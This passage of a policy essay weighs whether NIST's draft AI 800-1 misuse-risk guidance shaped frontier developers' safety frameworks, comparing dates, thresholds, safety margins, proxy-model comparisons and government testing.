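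AI 800-1 gives guidance on all three elements. In the second draft, NIST follows the AI RMF in defining risk as the probability of a harm combined with its magnitude, and it recommends estimating both for each threat profile (Practice 1.3). It also suggests a written analysis of how the evaluation tasks relate to the misuse risks, including uncertainties and limitations (Practice 4.1). The advice on choosing thresholds is in the first draft, where NIST told developers to base each risk threshold on an assessment of impact and to weigh it against the model's benefits.

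Nine months after the second draft of AI 800-1, and fifteen after the first, five of the largest developers often still did not address matters that NIST had covered. This is stronger evidence against NIST's influence than the missing citations, because a company can use guidance without citing it. If several companies had used NIST's guidance on these matters, they should have begun to explain in their frameworks how test results translate into risk.

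The frameworks are limited evidence because they are public summaries, and a company may keep its estimates of likelihood in internal records, as NIST allows. Developers may also have read NIST's advice and decided not to change their frameworks. A company that shared the GovAI researchers' doubts about such estimates would have had a reasonable case for staying with capability thresholds.

The Oxford memo found other gaps that a later revision might fill. Most frameworks were vague about whether the people responsible for risk would get enough money and staff, or didn't address it. They also planned for updates without explaining how they would make sure their whole risk management system was adequate and improving. If a company fixes these gaps now, it will be hard to tell whether NIST prompted the change. NIST advises planning the resources needed to manage misuse risk in Practice 2.2,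 but METR's sample also has sections on allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

In some respects, developers' frameworks were ahead of the formal standards. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, general risk management standards rarely feature outside evaluation and stress-testing, and those it compared don't explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents. Some developers had already included these practices in their frameworks, and NIST recommends them in AI 800-1. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* also places the Generative AI Profile among recent proposals that build indirectly on both the standards and the developers' frameworks.

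### The best case for NIST's influence

Someone who believes that NIST mattered more than all this suggests could point to three routes that a comparison of frameworks might miss.

In July 2024, NIST advised developers to leave a "margin of safety" between a model's estimated risk and the risk they would accept, and to widen it when risks were more severe or less certain. A year later, METR applied safety margins "based on uncertainty levels" in a sample drawn mainly from the EU Code.

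NIST had also suggested comparing a new model with a proxy model, and METR does something similar for biological weapons. METR presumes a model is in the dangerous tier if it scores about as well on relevant benchmarks as the three models whose developers had taken precautions. If the Code took these ideas from AI 800-1, then NIST influenced every company that follows the Code, even though those companies would not know to cite AI 800-1.

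This is possible, and the drafters' records could confirm it, but the present evidence shows only a resemblance between common ideas. Engineers add safety margins to bridges and aircraft, and AI developers routinely compare new models with old ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety buffer in its evaluations ten months before NIST's draft.

Developers could also have changed their practice through direct contact with NIST's staff. The US AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart in late 2024, while its staff were revising AI 800-1. In the second draft, NIST reports that the models did better on tasks with DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave them a Python environment and a set of bioinformatics programs. A developer that learned this could reasonably have added such tools to its own biological tests. It would have learned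 this from a conversation or a test report, before it appeared in the draft. This may be the most plausible way NIST's staff changed a developer's method, but the change would have come from their testing, not the guidance.

The guidance may also have helped companies outside the group that wrote the first frameworks. NIST notes that comparison with a proxy model is especially valuable for organizations with limited resources because it needs less testing infrastructure. A small developer can't easily run a laboratory study with novices, but it could compare its model with a larger company's on laboratory questions. If its own model did much worse, it could reasonably conclude that the risk was manageable. Such a company might rely on AI 800-1 far more than Anthropic does, but it is also less likely to publish a long framework that would show this.

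A more fundamental reply is that the dates are right but don't count against NIST. Writing down good practice that already exists is a large part of a standards body's job. The Oxford memo describes international standards as encoding practices developed over decades, and NIST announced the second draft as a set of "voluntary best practices". On this view, it's no criticism of NIST that Anthropic had capability levels in 2023 or that OpenAI had studied uplift by early 2024. NIST collected the methods of a few leading companies, had outsiders comment on them, and published them free for everyone else to use.

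I find this convincing as a defence of NIST's work, but it also changes what counts as success. If the purpose was to spread and harmonize good practice, the signs of success would be a shared vocabulary and adoption by companies that had no framework of their own, rather than changes at the leading developers.

The evidence on the first of these is mixed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* reports that the frameworks increasingly share a broad structure but often differ in their terms, processes and implementation. The shared structure also has an obvious source in Seoul. Harmonization can take many years, though, and NIST had published only a draft, so October 2025 may have been too early to judge.

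Adoption by newcomers is harder to assess because no one appears to have studied it systematically. Good evidence would be a company that had no misuse policy in July 2024 and later wrote one around the seven objectives in AI 800-1, with the records that NIST lists under each practice. The policy would clearly not predate the draft, and even the Seoul commitments would be a weak alternative explanation if the company had never signed them.
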